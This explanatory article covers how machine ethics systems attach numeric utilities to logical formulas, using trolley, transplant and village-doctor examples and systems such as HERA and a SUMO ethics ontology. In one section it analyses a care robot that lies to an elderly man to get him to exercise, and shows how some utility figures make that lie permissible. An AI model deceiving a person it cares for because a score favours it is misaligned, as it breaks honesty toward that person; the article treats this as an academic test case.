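# Assigning numeric utilities to logical formulas in machine ethics and value alignment

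## Formulas, utilities and utilitarian comparison

A utility assignment gives a number to each formula of a logical language. The formula describes an action or an outcome, and the number represents how good it is for the formula to be true. The claim that one act is better than another then becomes an inequality between two numbers, which a program can compute and a theorem prover (software that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises) can verify. This approach combines propositional logic with the concept of utility from economics and moral philosophy. Researchers in machine ethics and value alignment use it for different purposes.

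*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) describes machine ethics as the design of machines that can act ethically on their own. The field needs verdicts that a machine can compute. Some systems in the survey output a judgment on an action, as a rating on a scale or simply as "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Others choose the action and may carry it out. Assigning utilities is attractive for both tasks because comparing numbers takes little computation and leaves a record that a person can inspect.

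Value alignment is the attempt to make an AI system's values agree with human values. An easily computed utility does not help with this if it is the wrong one. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) points out that "human values" can mean either what people in fact find desirable or sound ethical principles. It cites research in which most people cheat by a small but significant amount. A machine that matched this conduct would presumably cheat a little too, so it would be aligned with human values in the first sense but not the second.

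### The trolley in propositional logic

A standard test case in both fields is the trolley problem, which *Artificial Morality and Machine Ethics* traces to the British philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Three atoms are enough to describe the case:

- s: the bystander throws the switch
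- d1: the one person on the side track dies
- d5: the five people on the main track die

An atom is a sentence that the logic treats as having no internal structure. The atom d5, for example, is just a symbol in the logic, and only the assigned utilities reflect that it concerns five people, or people at all.

Connectives combine atoms into larger formulas: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (inclusive or), → (if … then) and ↔ (if and only if). A formula is either an atom, ¬ followed by a formula, or two formulas joined by one of the other connectives. A literal is an atom or its negation, such as d1 or ¬d1. The conjunction s ∧ d1 ∧ ¬d5 consists of three literals and describes what happens if the bystander acts.

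A world assigns true or false to every atom, so n atoms give 2^n worlds. The trolley case has three atoms and therefore eight worlds.

| World | s | d1 | d5 | Deaths | Fits the story? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | true | 6 | no |
| w2 | true | true | false | 1 | yes |
| w3 | true | false | true | 5 | no |
| w4 | true | false | false | 0 | no |
| w5 | false | true | true | 6 | no |
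| w6 | false | true | false | 1 | no |
| w7 | false | false | true | 5 | yes |
| w8 | false | false | false | 0 | no |

Once each atom has a truth value in a world, the truth value of any formula can be worked out from its innermost parts outward. In w2, for example, d1 is true and d5 is false, so the conjunction d1 ∧ d5 is false and its negation, ¬(d1 ∧ d5), is true. The conditional needs more care because → matches the English "if" only loosely, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* stresses. The formula s → d1 is false only when s is true and d1 is false, so it is true in every world where the bystander does nothing. It is therefore odd to ask how good it is that s → d1 holds, because the question also covers those worlds.

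Only w2 and w7 fit the story, because the story adds two facts to the logic: d1 ↔ s and d5 ↔ ¬s. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) expresses the same facts, using different letters, as causal equations for HERA, a software library that robots can use to judge actions by several ethical principles.

Two formulas are logically equivalent when they are true in exactly the same worlds. For example, "not both groups die", ¬(d1 ∧ d5), is equivalent to "the one survives or the five survive", ¬d1 ∨ ¬d5. The atoms s and d1 go together in the story, but they are not equivalent, since in w3 and w4 the bystander throws the switch and the one person lives. Someone can therefore think the death is bad and the movement of the lever is neither good nor bad. It is much harder to see how one of two equivalent formulas could be better than the other, because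 they describe the same state of affairs in different words.

Any formula can be rewritten as a disjunction of conjunctions of literals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) does this by finding the worlds in which the formula is true, describing each with a conjunction of literals, and joining the descriptions with "or". Leaving s aside, d1 becomes (d1 ∧ d5) ∨ (d1 ∧ ¬d5), meaning that either the one person and the five all die, or the one dies and the five live. Anyone who assigns a number to d1 has to decide how to handle that "or". Except in toy cases, a designer can't avoid this problem by listing a number for every world, because twenty atoms already make more than a million worlds.

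### Rankings and interval scales

In the trolley case, d1 and d5 usually have disvalues of 1 and 5, or utilities of −1 and −5. Lindner and colleagues chose these figures to reflect the number of deaths. If a world without deaths gets 0, then w2 gets −1 and w7 gets −5. How much these numbers mean depends on their type of scale.

On an ordinal scale, utilities indicate only the order of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the basic theorem that, for a finite set of options, numbers can represent someone's preferences exactly when the preferences are complete (any two options are comparable) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) bases its case for utilities in AI on a similar claim about preferences over human histories. But any other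 numbers in the same order would represent the preferences equally well, so changing −5 to −5,000 leaves the ranking the same.

Averaging ordinal utilities is useless because any numbers in the same order represent the preferences equally well. In the encyclopedia's example, one pair of prospects has utilities 2 and 4, another has 0 and 5, and each member of a pair is equally likely. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the order of all four prospects, and so represents the same preferences, but the second pair now averages 5 and looks better.

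An interval scale also represents how far apart the options are. The classic way to find these distances, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to offer gambles. Suppose someone must choose between one certain death and a gamble that kills five people with probability p and nobody otherwise. With utilities of 0, −1 and −5 for zero, one and five deaths, the gamble has an average utility of −5p, so the two options are equally good when p is one fifth. Another person who values gambles by their average utility might rank the outcomes in the same order but be indifferent when p is one half. On that person's scale, five deaths are only twice as far below zero deaths as one death is.

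Even on an interval scale, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. If u represents someone's preferences, so does u′ = a·u + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings describe the same temperatures. The constant b cancels out of every difference, and a multiplies every difference equally, so the order of outcomes and the ratios between differences stay the same. Lindner and colleagues unintentionally illustrate this. Besides −1 and −5 for the deaths, they enter +1 and +5 for the deaths that do not happen, so throwing the switch comes to −1 + 5 = 4 and not throwing it comes to 1 − 5 = −4. These values are the original −1 and −5 doubled, plus 6, and the same conversion works for all eight worlds. On both scales, the step from no deaths to one and the step from one to five are in the ratio 1 to 4. But the claim that five deaths are "five times as bad" as one is true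 of the raw numbers −5 and −1 and false of −4 and 4. On an interval scale, it is meaningful only as a statement about distances from some third outcome, such as nobody dying.

### Act utilitarianism as a comparison of totals

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that makes right and wrong depend on the amount of good that results. Act utilitarianism applies the test to each act separately, where rule utilitarianism asks which general rules would do most good. Write U(a) for the total utility of what follows if the agent does a. Then

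a is permissible if and only if U(a) ≥ U(b) for every available alternative b.

With totals of −1 and −5, throwing the switch is permissible and leaving it is forbidden. When two acts tie for the highest total, both are permissible. Multiplying all totals by the same positive constant or adding the same constant to each does not change these verdicts. The test's simplicity appeals to programmers, and Tolmeijer and colleagues found that nearly all the consequentialist systems built by 2020 used the act version.

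The inequality does not include a way to obtain the totals it compares. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their utilitarian principle "presupposes some theory of what is good". At least three things have to be settled before the totals can be compared, and each can reverse the verdict on the trolley problem.

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, distinguishes an agent-neutral standpoint, from which everyone's interests weigh the same, from an agent-relative one, from which the agent may give more weight to family or friends. If the one person on the side track is the bystander's child, and the bystander gives that life ten times the weight of any other, then pulling the switch has a disvalue of 10 and leaving it alone has a disvalue of 5, so leaving it alone is the better choice. Roff objects that the neutral view cannot account for parents' special duties to their children, and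 that the relative view allows partiality that may harm everyone else.

Utility might be measured as pleasure, as the satisfaction of preferences, or as the satisfaction only of those preferences a well-informed person would have. In trolley cases, as Tolmeijer and colleagues note, programmers usually count deaths, while medicine has the quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by the patient's health during it. They warn that different measures can give different results. For example, if the one person in a trolley case has sixty healthy years ahead and each of the five has four, counting deaths favours throwing the switch, but counting healthy years favours leaving it, because twenty years are lost instead of sixty.

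The remaining choice is to sum utilities, and the 5 in the trolley example is already such a sum. It treats five people's deaths as five equal units, which requires a common scale for different people. Preferences alone do not provide one. In the encyclopedia's example, two people rank the same three holidays identically and would accept the same gambles, but this does not show whether a trip means as much to one as to the other. Even with a common scale, summing allows enough small goods to outweigh any loss. For this reason, *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) puts utilities into separate classes to handle outcomes that are immeasurably better or worse than others.

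A working program has to specify whose good counts, how to measure it, and how to choose an action. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes JEREMY, an early system that counts everyone the action affects, measures their good as pleasure, and selects the action with the greatest net pleasure. These are substantive moral positions that come from the designers rather than from the logic.

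### Two notions of utility

"Utility" can mean different things in a program and in moral theory. For classical utilitarians, utility is something good in itself, such as happiness, and an ethical act produces as much of it as possible. In decision theory and most software, a utility is a number that represents a preference. Kim and colleagues point out that a system can assign higher utilities to whatever people prefer, but people may prefer things out of prejudice or mere personal desire, and the number then reflects the prejudice. Suppose the owner of a trolley controller dislikes the person on the side track and enters −10 for d1. The controller will then maximize utility in the programmer's sense and let five people die.

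Roff argues that a reinforcement learning system, which is trained to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, follows the same logic as a utilitarian who seeks the greatest pleasure, and is in effect a mathematical version of one. She seems right about the form of the reasoning, since both maximize a quantity and both go wrong when someone has specified that quantity badly. But her argument doesn't address the point Kim and colleagues make, which concerns what the quantity is. A maximizer that uses values of −10 and −5 has the same form as one that uses −1 and −5, and we can determine which has the disvalues right only through moral argument.

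### Tracking moral judgments

Because the numbers can carry more or less information, "this assignment agrees with that person's morality" can mean more or less as well. An assignment tracks the moral judgments of an agent (a person, a group or a machine) when it matches them in one of these strengths:

- **Same verdicts.** Together with a rule for turning numbers into verdicts, the assignment classifies each act as permissible, forbidden or obligatory exactly as the agent does.
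- **Same ranking.** For any A and B under comparison, u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the agent judges A to be at least as good as B.
- **Same ratios of differences.** The ranking agrees, and whenever the agent judges the gap between A and B to be k times the gap between C and D, the gap between their utilities is k times as large too.

The third strength includes the second by definition. The second implies the first only if the agent derives its verdicts from the ranking by the same rule. For example, a person can consistently believe that one death is a better outcome than five and that throwing the switch is forbidden.

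## Utility functions that take formulas as arguments

In the trolley example, the number −5 is assigned to the formula d5 but is not part of the logic. A program can look the number up, but a theorem prover can't use it as a premise, and no formula can express that the bystander believes d5 to be worse than d1. To make both possible, the utility function u has to be a symbol of the logical language and take a formula as its argument. First-order logic, which most theorem provers use, does not allow such a function.

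### Terms, formulas and quotation

First-order logic extends propositional logic with objects, relations between objects, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Its expressions are either terms, which name objects, or formulas, which are true or false. A function takes terms and produces a term. *Standard Upper Ontology Knowledge Interchange Format* (Pease, 2004) gives the example `(GovernmentFn Germany)`, which names the German government and is neither true nor false. The expression u(d5) is ungrammatical because d5 is a formula and the function u requires a term.

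Pease's document defines SUO-KIF, a language for writing general knowledge in logical form. Its grammar allows sentences as terms, so `(believes Mary (likes John Sue))` is well formed even though the second argument of "believes" is itself true or false. Pease calls this a higher-order expression because it goes beyond first-order logic. KIF, the older language from which he derived SUO-KIF, stayed first-order by using a quotation mark to turn the inner formula into a term, as in `(believes Mary '(likes John Sue))`. However, a prover treats the quoted formula as an opaque label, so it cannot recognize that `'(likes John Sue)` and `'(not (not (likes John Sue)))` are related. Pease drops the mark and leaves the builders of reasoning software to decide how to interpret the inner formula.

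Higher-order logic allows functions to take formulas as arguments, but the simplest version doesn't work for utilities. If a formula stands only for its truth value, u has only two possible arguments, true and false, and so at most two values. In w7, where the bystander does nothing, "the five die" and "the one person lives" are both true, so they would have the same utility.

Possible worlds solve this problem. *The Higher-Order Prover Leo-III (Extended Version)* (2018) shows how the prover Leo-III translates statements about necessity and possibility. The translation adds a type for worlds and turns each proposition into a function from worlds to truth values. For example, d5 becomes the function that is true in w1, w3, w5 and w7 and false in the other four worlds. A utility function that takes these functions as arguments can distinguish 2^8 = 256 propositions in the trolley case instead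 of two.

### An ethics ontology in SUMO

An ontology, in computer science, is a vocabulary of concepts together with axioms that relate them. SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, uses SUO-KIF, and Ontology Portal's *Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO)* describes it and its extensions as the largest public formal ontology in existence. It treats formulas as a class of their own. In the University of Ottawa's *SUMO Glossary Help*, for example, the connective "if … then" takes two arguments of the class Formula. A designer could introduce a utility function in the same style with two statements:

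`(domain UtilityFn 1 Formula)`
`(range UtilityFn RealNumber)`

The utility function takes a formula as its argument and returns a real number. The ontology can therefore express the claim that one outcome is better than another as a sentence, which can appear in axioms, conjectures, or descriptions of someone's beliefs.

Zarathustra Goertzel began an ethics ontology in SUMO in 2022. According to his README, *Formalization of Ethical Theory*, on the code index Ecosyste.ms, the project aims to define deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), virtue ethics and utilitarianism precisely in one framework. Users could then add a particular theory, such as a set of rules or a utility function, and reason about it with a theorem prover. Goertzel chose SUMO because its more than 20,000 concepts and 80,000 statements make realistic situations easier to describe. He conjectures that each of the three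 theories can embed the other two.

In the first draft, the theories closest to logic were the easiest. Goertzel started with moral nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong, then moved to deontology because it already consists of rules. Utilitarianism raised the question of how to represent a utility function and the function that aggregates utilities. He also wondered whether SUMO's existing notions of obligation and permission were enough, and concluded that SUMO probably needed new attributes for moral good and bad.

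#### The transplant example

The project's worked example comes from a familiar dilemma. Five patients are dying, and a surgeon could save them all with the organs of one healthy person. Goertzel cut this down to one dying and one healthy patient and wrote a rule for each theory:

- **Deontology:** the surgery happens when there is informed consent.
- **Virtue ethics:** the surgery happens when there is consent and the surgeon is practically wise.
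- **Utilitarianism:** the surgery happens if and only if utility after the surgery is greater than utility before it.

Only the utilitarian rule is a biconditional, so if utility does not rise, the surgeon doesn't operate. The deontological rule implies nothing when consent is missing, so a prover cannot derive whether the surgery happens.

The utilitarian rule also differs from the act utilitarian test because it compares utility before and after an act, rather than comparing the act with its alternatives. If each death in the original dilemma has a utility of −1, the utility is 0 before the surgery, when all six people are alive, and −1 afterwards, when the donor is dead. The surgeon therefore doesn't operate. But five people die without the surgery, so the act utilitarian test requires it, since −1 is better than −5. The before-and-after rule gives the same result only if the utility before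 the surgery already includes those five future deaths. Goertzel seems to have run into a related difficulty, since he concluded that the definitions would be cleaner if he built them around a "choice point" at which an agent has several options.

He thinks the dilemma remains when the number of patients is reduced to one. For a utilitarian who counts deaths, this depends on the organ. If the donor dies, one death replaces another and nothing improves. If the surgeon takes one kidney, both people live. Goertzel wanted to include the fact that healthy primates have two kidneys, but he ran out of time.

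#### What Vampire proved and what the translation lost

Goertzel exported the example to TPTP, a standard input format for theorem provers, and used Vampire, a prover for first-order logic, to prove the three inferences. In the utilitarian proof, the conclusion that the surgery happens follows directly from the rule and the premise that utility is higher after the surgery. Vampire doesn't work out whether utility rises, so someone has to supply that premise.

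The conclusion is also weaker than the one Goertzel wanted, which was that the surgeon is permitted to operate. SUMO can express this by attributing permission to a formula, but the export to TPTP did not handle such operators well, so "may operate" became "operates". This makes wrongdoing impossible to describe. If a surgeon operates even though utility falls, that fact contradicts the utilitarian rule, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. With a permission operator, the same fact would mean only that the surgeon did something forbidden.

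This loss affects a fairly small part of SUMO, but that part includes any utility function that takes a formula as its argument, because such a function is a higher-order construct. TPTP's *SUMO* describes the ontology as mostly first-order with some genuinely higher-order constructs. *Improving the Competency of First-Order Ontologies* (2015) reports that the Adimen-SUMO project reworked about 88% of it into first-order form.

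Goertzel also found that modern provers don't work very well with numbers, and he suspects that this added to his confusion about representing utility functions. In pure first-order logic, "5" and "1" are just names, like "Germany", and a prover can't conclude that 5 is greater than 1 unless it has axioms or a special procedure for arithmetic. A single comparison needs only one fact of this kind, but adding up utility over many people and many moments requires arithmetic at each step of the search for a proof.

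Provers have since become better suited to the task. *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics* (2022) tested provers on problems about necessity and possibility. Across all but one of the logics tested, systems given the problems in higher-order form, including Vampire, together solved 15.3% more than provers built for modal logic and 9.3% more than systems given them in typed first-order form. But the translation of SUMO is still incomplete. *Translating SUMO-K to Higher-Order Set Theory* (2023) covers higher-order parts of the ontology but skips formulas that attribute necessity to other formulas, and leaves adding worlds to future work.

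A designer can also skip the first-order export. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) encodes the philosopher Alan Gewirth's moral theory directly in higher-order logic, where automated provers helped uncover hidden problems in his argument. Gewirth's theory is about rights rather than utilities, but the method keeps the operators that Goertzel lost.

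Goertzel's later README, also titled *Formalization of Ethical Theory*, points to a final draft from his full-time work on the project (`formal_ethics_seed_ontology_mvpoc.kif`) and to a wiki that gives the major definitions in English and in formal terms. He describes the ontology there as "(semi)-formal" and the transplant example as "overly simplified". The example shows that first-order logic can express the step from comparing utilities to making a decision, but it doesn't test a utility function on formulas, because the first-order version doesn't need one.

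### Utilities of conditions, alternatives and transitions

Other researchers attach the numbers to objects that stand for outcomes. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, do this in the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic with operators for belief, knowledge, intention and obligation. Two of them had used it in 2017 to automate the doctrine of double effect. The operators take formulas as arguments: B(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes at time t that φ, where φ can be any formula. The utility function does not. It takes a fluent, which is a condition that can change over time, such as a patient's being in pain. Fluents are terms, and a separate expression, holds(f, t), turns a fluent into a formula. The utility function

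μ : Fluent × Time → ℝ

therefore respects the grammar of first-order logic.

Govindarajulu and colleagues build μ from the utilities of individual agents. If ν(a, f, t) is the utility of fluent f for agent a at time t, then μ(f, t) is the sum of these numbers over all agents. An event gets its utility from the fluents it starts and stops. For an event e at time t and a horizon H, the last moment that counts, the total is

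μ̄(e, t) = Σ (from y = t + 1 to H) [ Σ μ(f, y) over fluents that e starts − Σ μ(f, y) over fluents that e stops ].

Suppose a painkiller stops pain, which has a utility of −2 per hour, and starts drowsiness, which has a utility of −1 per hour. The total utility of taking it is 3 × (−1 − (−2)) = 3 over a three-hour horizon and 6 over a six-hour horizon. The sum runs to the horizon whether or not the fluents still hold, so if the painkiller wears off after an hour, the total still includes 1 for each remaining hour unless the designer adds a correction.

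Because utilities are part of this system's language, agents can have beliefs about them. The researchers want a machine to learn virtues from people it admires. Roughly, agent a admires b's action if a is pleased and believes that the action's total utility is positive. Since this inequality is inside the belief operator, a can be mistaken about it. The first version of the definition also required a to believe that the action brings about nothing with negative utility. Nobody could then admire the bystander who throws the switch, because doing so brings about a death. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) drops this condition.

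In the later paper's marketplace simulation, one agent truthfully reports that one item is new and another is old. A second agent regards the first as an exemplar, and the prover derives from these reports that the second agent has the trait of stating what it believes when the statement has positive utility. When asked about a third item, the second agent answers accurately, and the prover takes 3.6 seconds. The result depends on honest statements having positive utility, a value the logic doesn't provide. Both 2018 papers list the "nature and source of the utility functions" among the questions for future research. This gap is large because a designer who chose other numbers could use the same logic to make an agent admire and imitate a successful liar.

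Michael DeBellis attaches value to the alternatives in a choice. *A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology* (2019) presents his ontology, named after the hypothesis that humans have an innate moral faculty comparable to the innate grammar proposed by Noam Chomsky. The ontology uses OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which describes individuals, classes and relations but doesn't allow formulas as arguments. A moral choice has at least two alternatives, which are events, and at most one of them is the decision. Utilitarianism is one of the rules for selecting among the alternatives, as is the golden rule. This is the structure Goertzel was looking for with his choice points, and it matches the act utilitarian test. But an event such as "the trolley kills five hikers" has no logical parts in the ontology, so if a new scenario has six hikers, the logic can't derive the new event's value from the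 old one's.

Planning systems can assign utilities without using descriptions of outcomes. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) assigns them to transitions from one state to another. In its "Lost Insulin" example, a death has a utility of −10. One action either leaves the state unchanged, with a utility of 0, or leads to a transition with a utility of −10. Stealing leads to a transition with a utility of −20. The planner weights these utilities by their probabilities. A transition has the same utility however it is described, so the designer never has to decide whether two descriptions should get the same number.

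### Must equivalent formulas have the same utility?

When a utility function takes formulas as arguments, its designer has to ask whether logically equivalent formulas, which are true in the same worlds, can have different utilities. The answer depends largely on how the system represents outcomes.

| Representation | What receives the number | Can equivalent descriptions differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted formulas | a string of symbols | yes |
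| Formulas in SUO-KIF | a formula | depends on the reasoning software |
| Higher-order logic with worlds | a function from worlds to truth values | no |
| Fluents (Govindarajulu and colleagues) | a named condition at a time | yes, if they have different names |

Suppose a designer has one fluent for "the five are dead" and another for "the five are not alive", with an axiom that each holds exactly when the other does. The axiom makes the two formulas equivalent, but the two terms can still name different objects, so μ can give them different values. If an event starts both fluents, the total counts the deaths twice.

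Suppose that u(d1) = −1 and u(d5) = −5, but that u(¬¬d5) = −0.5 because of an oversight. The formula ¬¬d5 ("it is not the case that five do not die") describes the same deaths as d5. Yet a program throws the switch if it compares d1 with d5, but not if it compares d1 with ¬¬d5, because −0.5 is greater than −1. Provers and other tools routinely simplify formulas by removing double negations, so a technical step that should have no moral significance could determine who dies.

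These utilities would also lead an agent to make pointless sacrifices. The utility assigned to ¬¬d5 is 4.5 higher than that of d5, so the agent would accept a loss of 1 to have ¬¬d5 instead of d5, even though the same five people die either way.

The assignment is contradictory in higher-order logic with worlds, because d5 and ¬¬d5 are the same function there. So u(d5) = u(¬¬d5), which implies that −5 = −0.5. A prover could then derive both that throwing the switch is permissible and that it is forbidden.

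So if u(A) is to express how good it is for A to be true, it has to meet this requirement:

If A and B are logically equivalent, then u(A) = u(B).

A designer can't ensure that logically equivalent formulas get the same utility by checking formulas one at a time, because d5 alone has infinitely many equivalents, including d5 ∧ d5 and d5 ∨ d5. Some plausible rules also fail. For example, a program that adds up the utilities of the formulas joined by "and" gives d5 ∧ d5 a utility of −10, although d5 has a utility of −5. The requirement holds automatically if a formula's utility depends only on the set of worlds in which the formula is true.

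An axiom that writes the requirement into the ontology must say that u(A) = u(B) if A ↔ B holds necessarily. If A ↔ B only had to be true, the axiom would apply whenever A and B happened to have the same truth value. In the trolley story, the bystander throws the switch exactly when the one person dies, so the movement of the lever would be as bad as the death. All true formulas would have the same utility, and so would all false ones, which is the two-value problem again. The correct axiom therefore needs a necessity operator, which is one of the operators that a plain first-order export tends to lose.

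The designer also has to decide which worlds to consider. If an ontology defines a death as the end of a life, it seems right to exclude worlds that violate this definition, so that "five people die" and "five lives end" have the same utility. But the link between the switch and the one death is a fact about the tracks. If the designer also excludes worlds without that link, the switch and the death become equivalent, and the system can no longer treat the death as bad and the switch as neutral.

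Even a correct axiom may be of limited use, because equivalence can be hard to detect and a prover may never establish that the axiom applies. For propositional formulas with n atoms, the obvious method compares the formulas in 2^n worlds, and no known method is fast in every case. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide equivalence for every pair of first-order formulas.

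People have the same limitation. Agents in the cognitive calculus believe whatever follows from their beliefs, but Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge that humans do not. Someone can dislike an outcome under one description and fail to recognize it under another. For example, a patient might accept an operation when told that nine in ten people survive it, but refuse when told that one in ten dies.

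Language models may also respond differently to different descriptions. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, two prompts about directing resources to rural branches instead of urban ones. One emphasized how much rural users would gain, and the other emphasized the loss of efficiency and total usage. The study then translated the model's answers into modal logic to look for conflicts. This method could expose a violation of the equivalence requirement, but these prompts don't test it cleanly, because a gain for rural users doesn't imply a loss of total usage, or vice versa. A model that gave different answers might have been reacting to different information. A stricter test would use two descriptions that are true in exactly the same worlds.

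The requirement is unsuitable for predicting what such a person or model will say, because an assignment that satisfies it can't match the judgments of anyone who ranks "five die" below "not: not five die". Quoted formulas work better for this because they can record a separate reaction to each wording. But those numbers measure reactions to sentences, and a system that used them to choose between outcomes would repeat the mistake with the trolley.

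Sometimes the wording itself has consequences. A doctor who tells a family "he did not survive" may cause less distress than one who says "he is dead". This is compatible with the requirement, because the two utterances are different events that a designer can represent with separate atoms. The utterances can then have different utilities while the patient's death has the same utility in both cases.

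## Adding the utilities of parts

The simplest extension rule gives a number to each literal and adds the numbers up over a conjunction. Lindner and colleagues use it in HERA, where it produces the trolley totals of 4 and −4 from these utilities:

u(d1) = −1, u(¬d1) = 1, u(d5) = −5, u(¬d5) = 5

Moving the switch has a utility of 0, so throwing it, s ∧ d1 ∧ ¬d5, has a total utility of 0 − 1 + 5 = 4, and leaving it alone, ¬s ∧ ¬d1 ∧ d5, has a total of 0 + 1 − 5 = −4. An assignment that follows this rule is additive, meaning that each literal contributes the same amount whatever else is true.

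HERA's formal definition assigns utilities only to variables (actions and consequences), but its examples also assign them to negations. This doesn't affect how complete worlds compare, because each atom p contributes either u(p) or u(¬p) to a world's total, so only the gap u(p) − u(¬p) matters. In the trolley case the gaps are −2 and −10, so a world's total is 6, minus 2 if the one person dies and minus 10 if the five die.

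Survival has positive utility because HERA also contains principles that depend on whether a single consequence is good. Its version of the doctrine of double effect permits an act only if the agent intends some consequence with positive utility. The bystander intends the five to survive, so ¬d5 must have a utility above 0.

Negations also matter when a conjunction leaves atoms out. With the numbers above, u(d1) = −1 but u(d1 ∧ ¬d5) = 4. If negations are worth 0, both formulas get −1, as if the death of the one guaranteed that the five survive. The additive rule is reliable only when it compares complete descriptions.

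### Why disjunctions are left out

Lindner and colleagues leave the utility of disjunctions undefined. The formula d1 ∨ d5 ("someone dies") is true if only the one dies, only the five die, or all six die, and these outcomes have utilities of 4, −4 and −6. The utilities of d1 and d5 don't determine which of these values, or which mixture of them, the disjunction should get.

Adding over "or" as well as "and" would give −1 − 5 = −6, so "someone dies" would have the same utility as "everyone dies". It would also violate the requirement that equivalent formulas have equal utilities. The formula d5 is equivalent to (d5 ∧ d1) ∨ (d5 ∧ ¬d1). The two conjunctions have utilities of −6 and −4, which add up to −10, but d5 has a utility of −5.

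HERA does not need disjunctions because its causal equations work out every consequence of each action, so the program always compares full conjunctions. Assigning a utility to a formula that leaves something undetermined requires a different rule.

### Counting one harm twice

HERA collects the consequences of an option in a set, so a repeated literal counts once and d5 ∧ d5 can't have a utility of −10. But HERA can still count the same harm twice if two different literals describe it.

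Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot that tries to get an elderly man, Mr. Smith, to exercise. It falsely tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. The false belief has a utility of −1, good health 5 and poor health −5, so lying has a total utility of 4 and not lying has −5. They note that a deontologist could assign the −1 to the act of lying instead. A designer who assigns −1 to both counts the lie twice, unless she thinks lying is bad apart from the false belief it produces.

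With these figures the lie still scores higher, 3 to −5. Suppose instead that the false belief has utility −2, health has 3 and poor health has 0. If only the false belief counts against the lie, the lie scores 1 against 0 and is permissible. If the act of lying also has utility −2, the lie scores −1 and is forbidden, even though the robot would say the same words to the same man with the same results.

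Benefits can be counted more than once in the same way. Mr. Smith becomes motivated, so he exercises, so he is healthy, and HERA's model assigns a utility only to his health. If motivation and exercise also had utilities of 5 each, lying would total 14. The principle would then permit a lie whose false belief had a disvalue of up to 20, where the original numbers allow at most 10. Lindner and colleagues avoid this double counting in their boat example, where a crew can save three people on an overloaded boat by throwing the biggest person into the sea. They assign utilities to the deaths but not to the sinking of the boat, presumably because the sinking is bad only because people drown.

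Assigning utilities only to what is good or bad in itself is sensible, but deciding what qualifies takes moral argument, and nothing in the logic shows when two atoms overlap. Telling the program that they overlap doesn't solve the problem either. Let l mean that the robot lies and b that Mr. Smith has the false belief, and suppose the designer excludes every world in which one is true without the other. Then b and l ∧ b are equivalent, so they must have the same utility. The additive rule gives l ∧ b a utility of u(l) + u(b), so u(l) must be 0. By the same argument, u(b) must be 0 too, and the utilities no longer count the harm. The designer must either drop one of the atoms or apply the rule only to complete worlds, where l and b always occur together and the full utility can be assigned to either.

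### Values that depend on each other

An additive assignment also assumes that a thing is worth the same no matter what accompanies it. *More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Uckelman 2009), a dissertation on preferences over combinations of items, gives counterexamples. A second ice cream cone is worth less than the first, and the right to take off from one airport is useless without the right to land at another.

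This error can lead a program to choose the option that kills more people. Suppose the side track in a trolley case holds the only two doctors of a remote village, and the main track holds five strangers. If one doctor dies, the other can treat everyone, but if both die, ten patients will die untreated. Let x and y stand for the doctors' deaths, and count −1 for each death that results, including patients' deaths. Then x alone and y alone each have a utility of −1, but x and y together have −12. An additive program that has learned the utilities of x and y separately calculates −2 for the side track and −5 for the main track. It throws the switch, and twelve people die instead of five.

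Other numbers don't help. If each doctor's death gets −6, the sum for both is right, but one doctor's death then counts for more than the deaths of five strangers. In fact every additive assignment satisfies

u(x ∧ y) + u(¬x ∧ ¬y) = u(x ∧ ¬y) + u(¬x ∧ y)

because the same four literals appear on both sides. In the village, the left side is −12 + 0 and the right side is −1 − 1. (Some judgments rule out every additive assignment through their ranking alone, without any information about distances.)

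In HERA, the designer can work around this by adding a consequence v, "the village has no doctor", with the causal equation v := x ∧ y and a utility of −10 for the patients. The sum is then −1 − 1 − 10 = −12, the intended value. So whether a utility function counts as additive depends partly on which atoms the designer chooses. But v only names a conjunction, and a designer who needs a new atom for every interaction might as well assign the utility to the conjunction directly.

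### Weighted goals

Researchers on preferences developed this idea for problems such as auctions and group decisions. Lang (2003), in *Logical preference representation and combinatorial vote*, considers people who must agree on a menu and whose favourite wine depends on the dishes. With six choices for each of three courses and the wine, there are 1,296 menus, too many for anyone to rate one by one. Among the languages he surveys is one in which each person lists goals, which are formulas, and gives each goal a number called its weight. Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang (2006), in *Expressive Power of Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling*, study the version that adds the weights:

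u(w) = the sum of the weights of all goals that are true in world w.

Three weighted goals describe the village: (x, −1), (y, −1) and (x ∧ y, −10). The third is an interaction term, which corrects the sum of the first two when x and y are both true.

| World | Goals that are true | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| both doctors live | none | 0 |
| only the first dies | x | −1 |
| only the second dies | y | −1 |
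| both die | x, y, x ∧ y | −1 − 1 − 10 = −12 |

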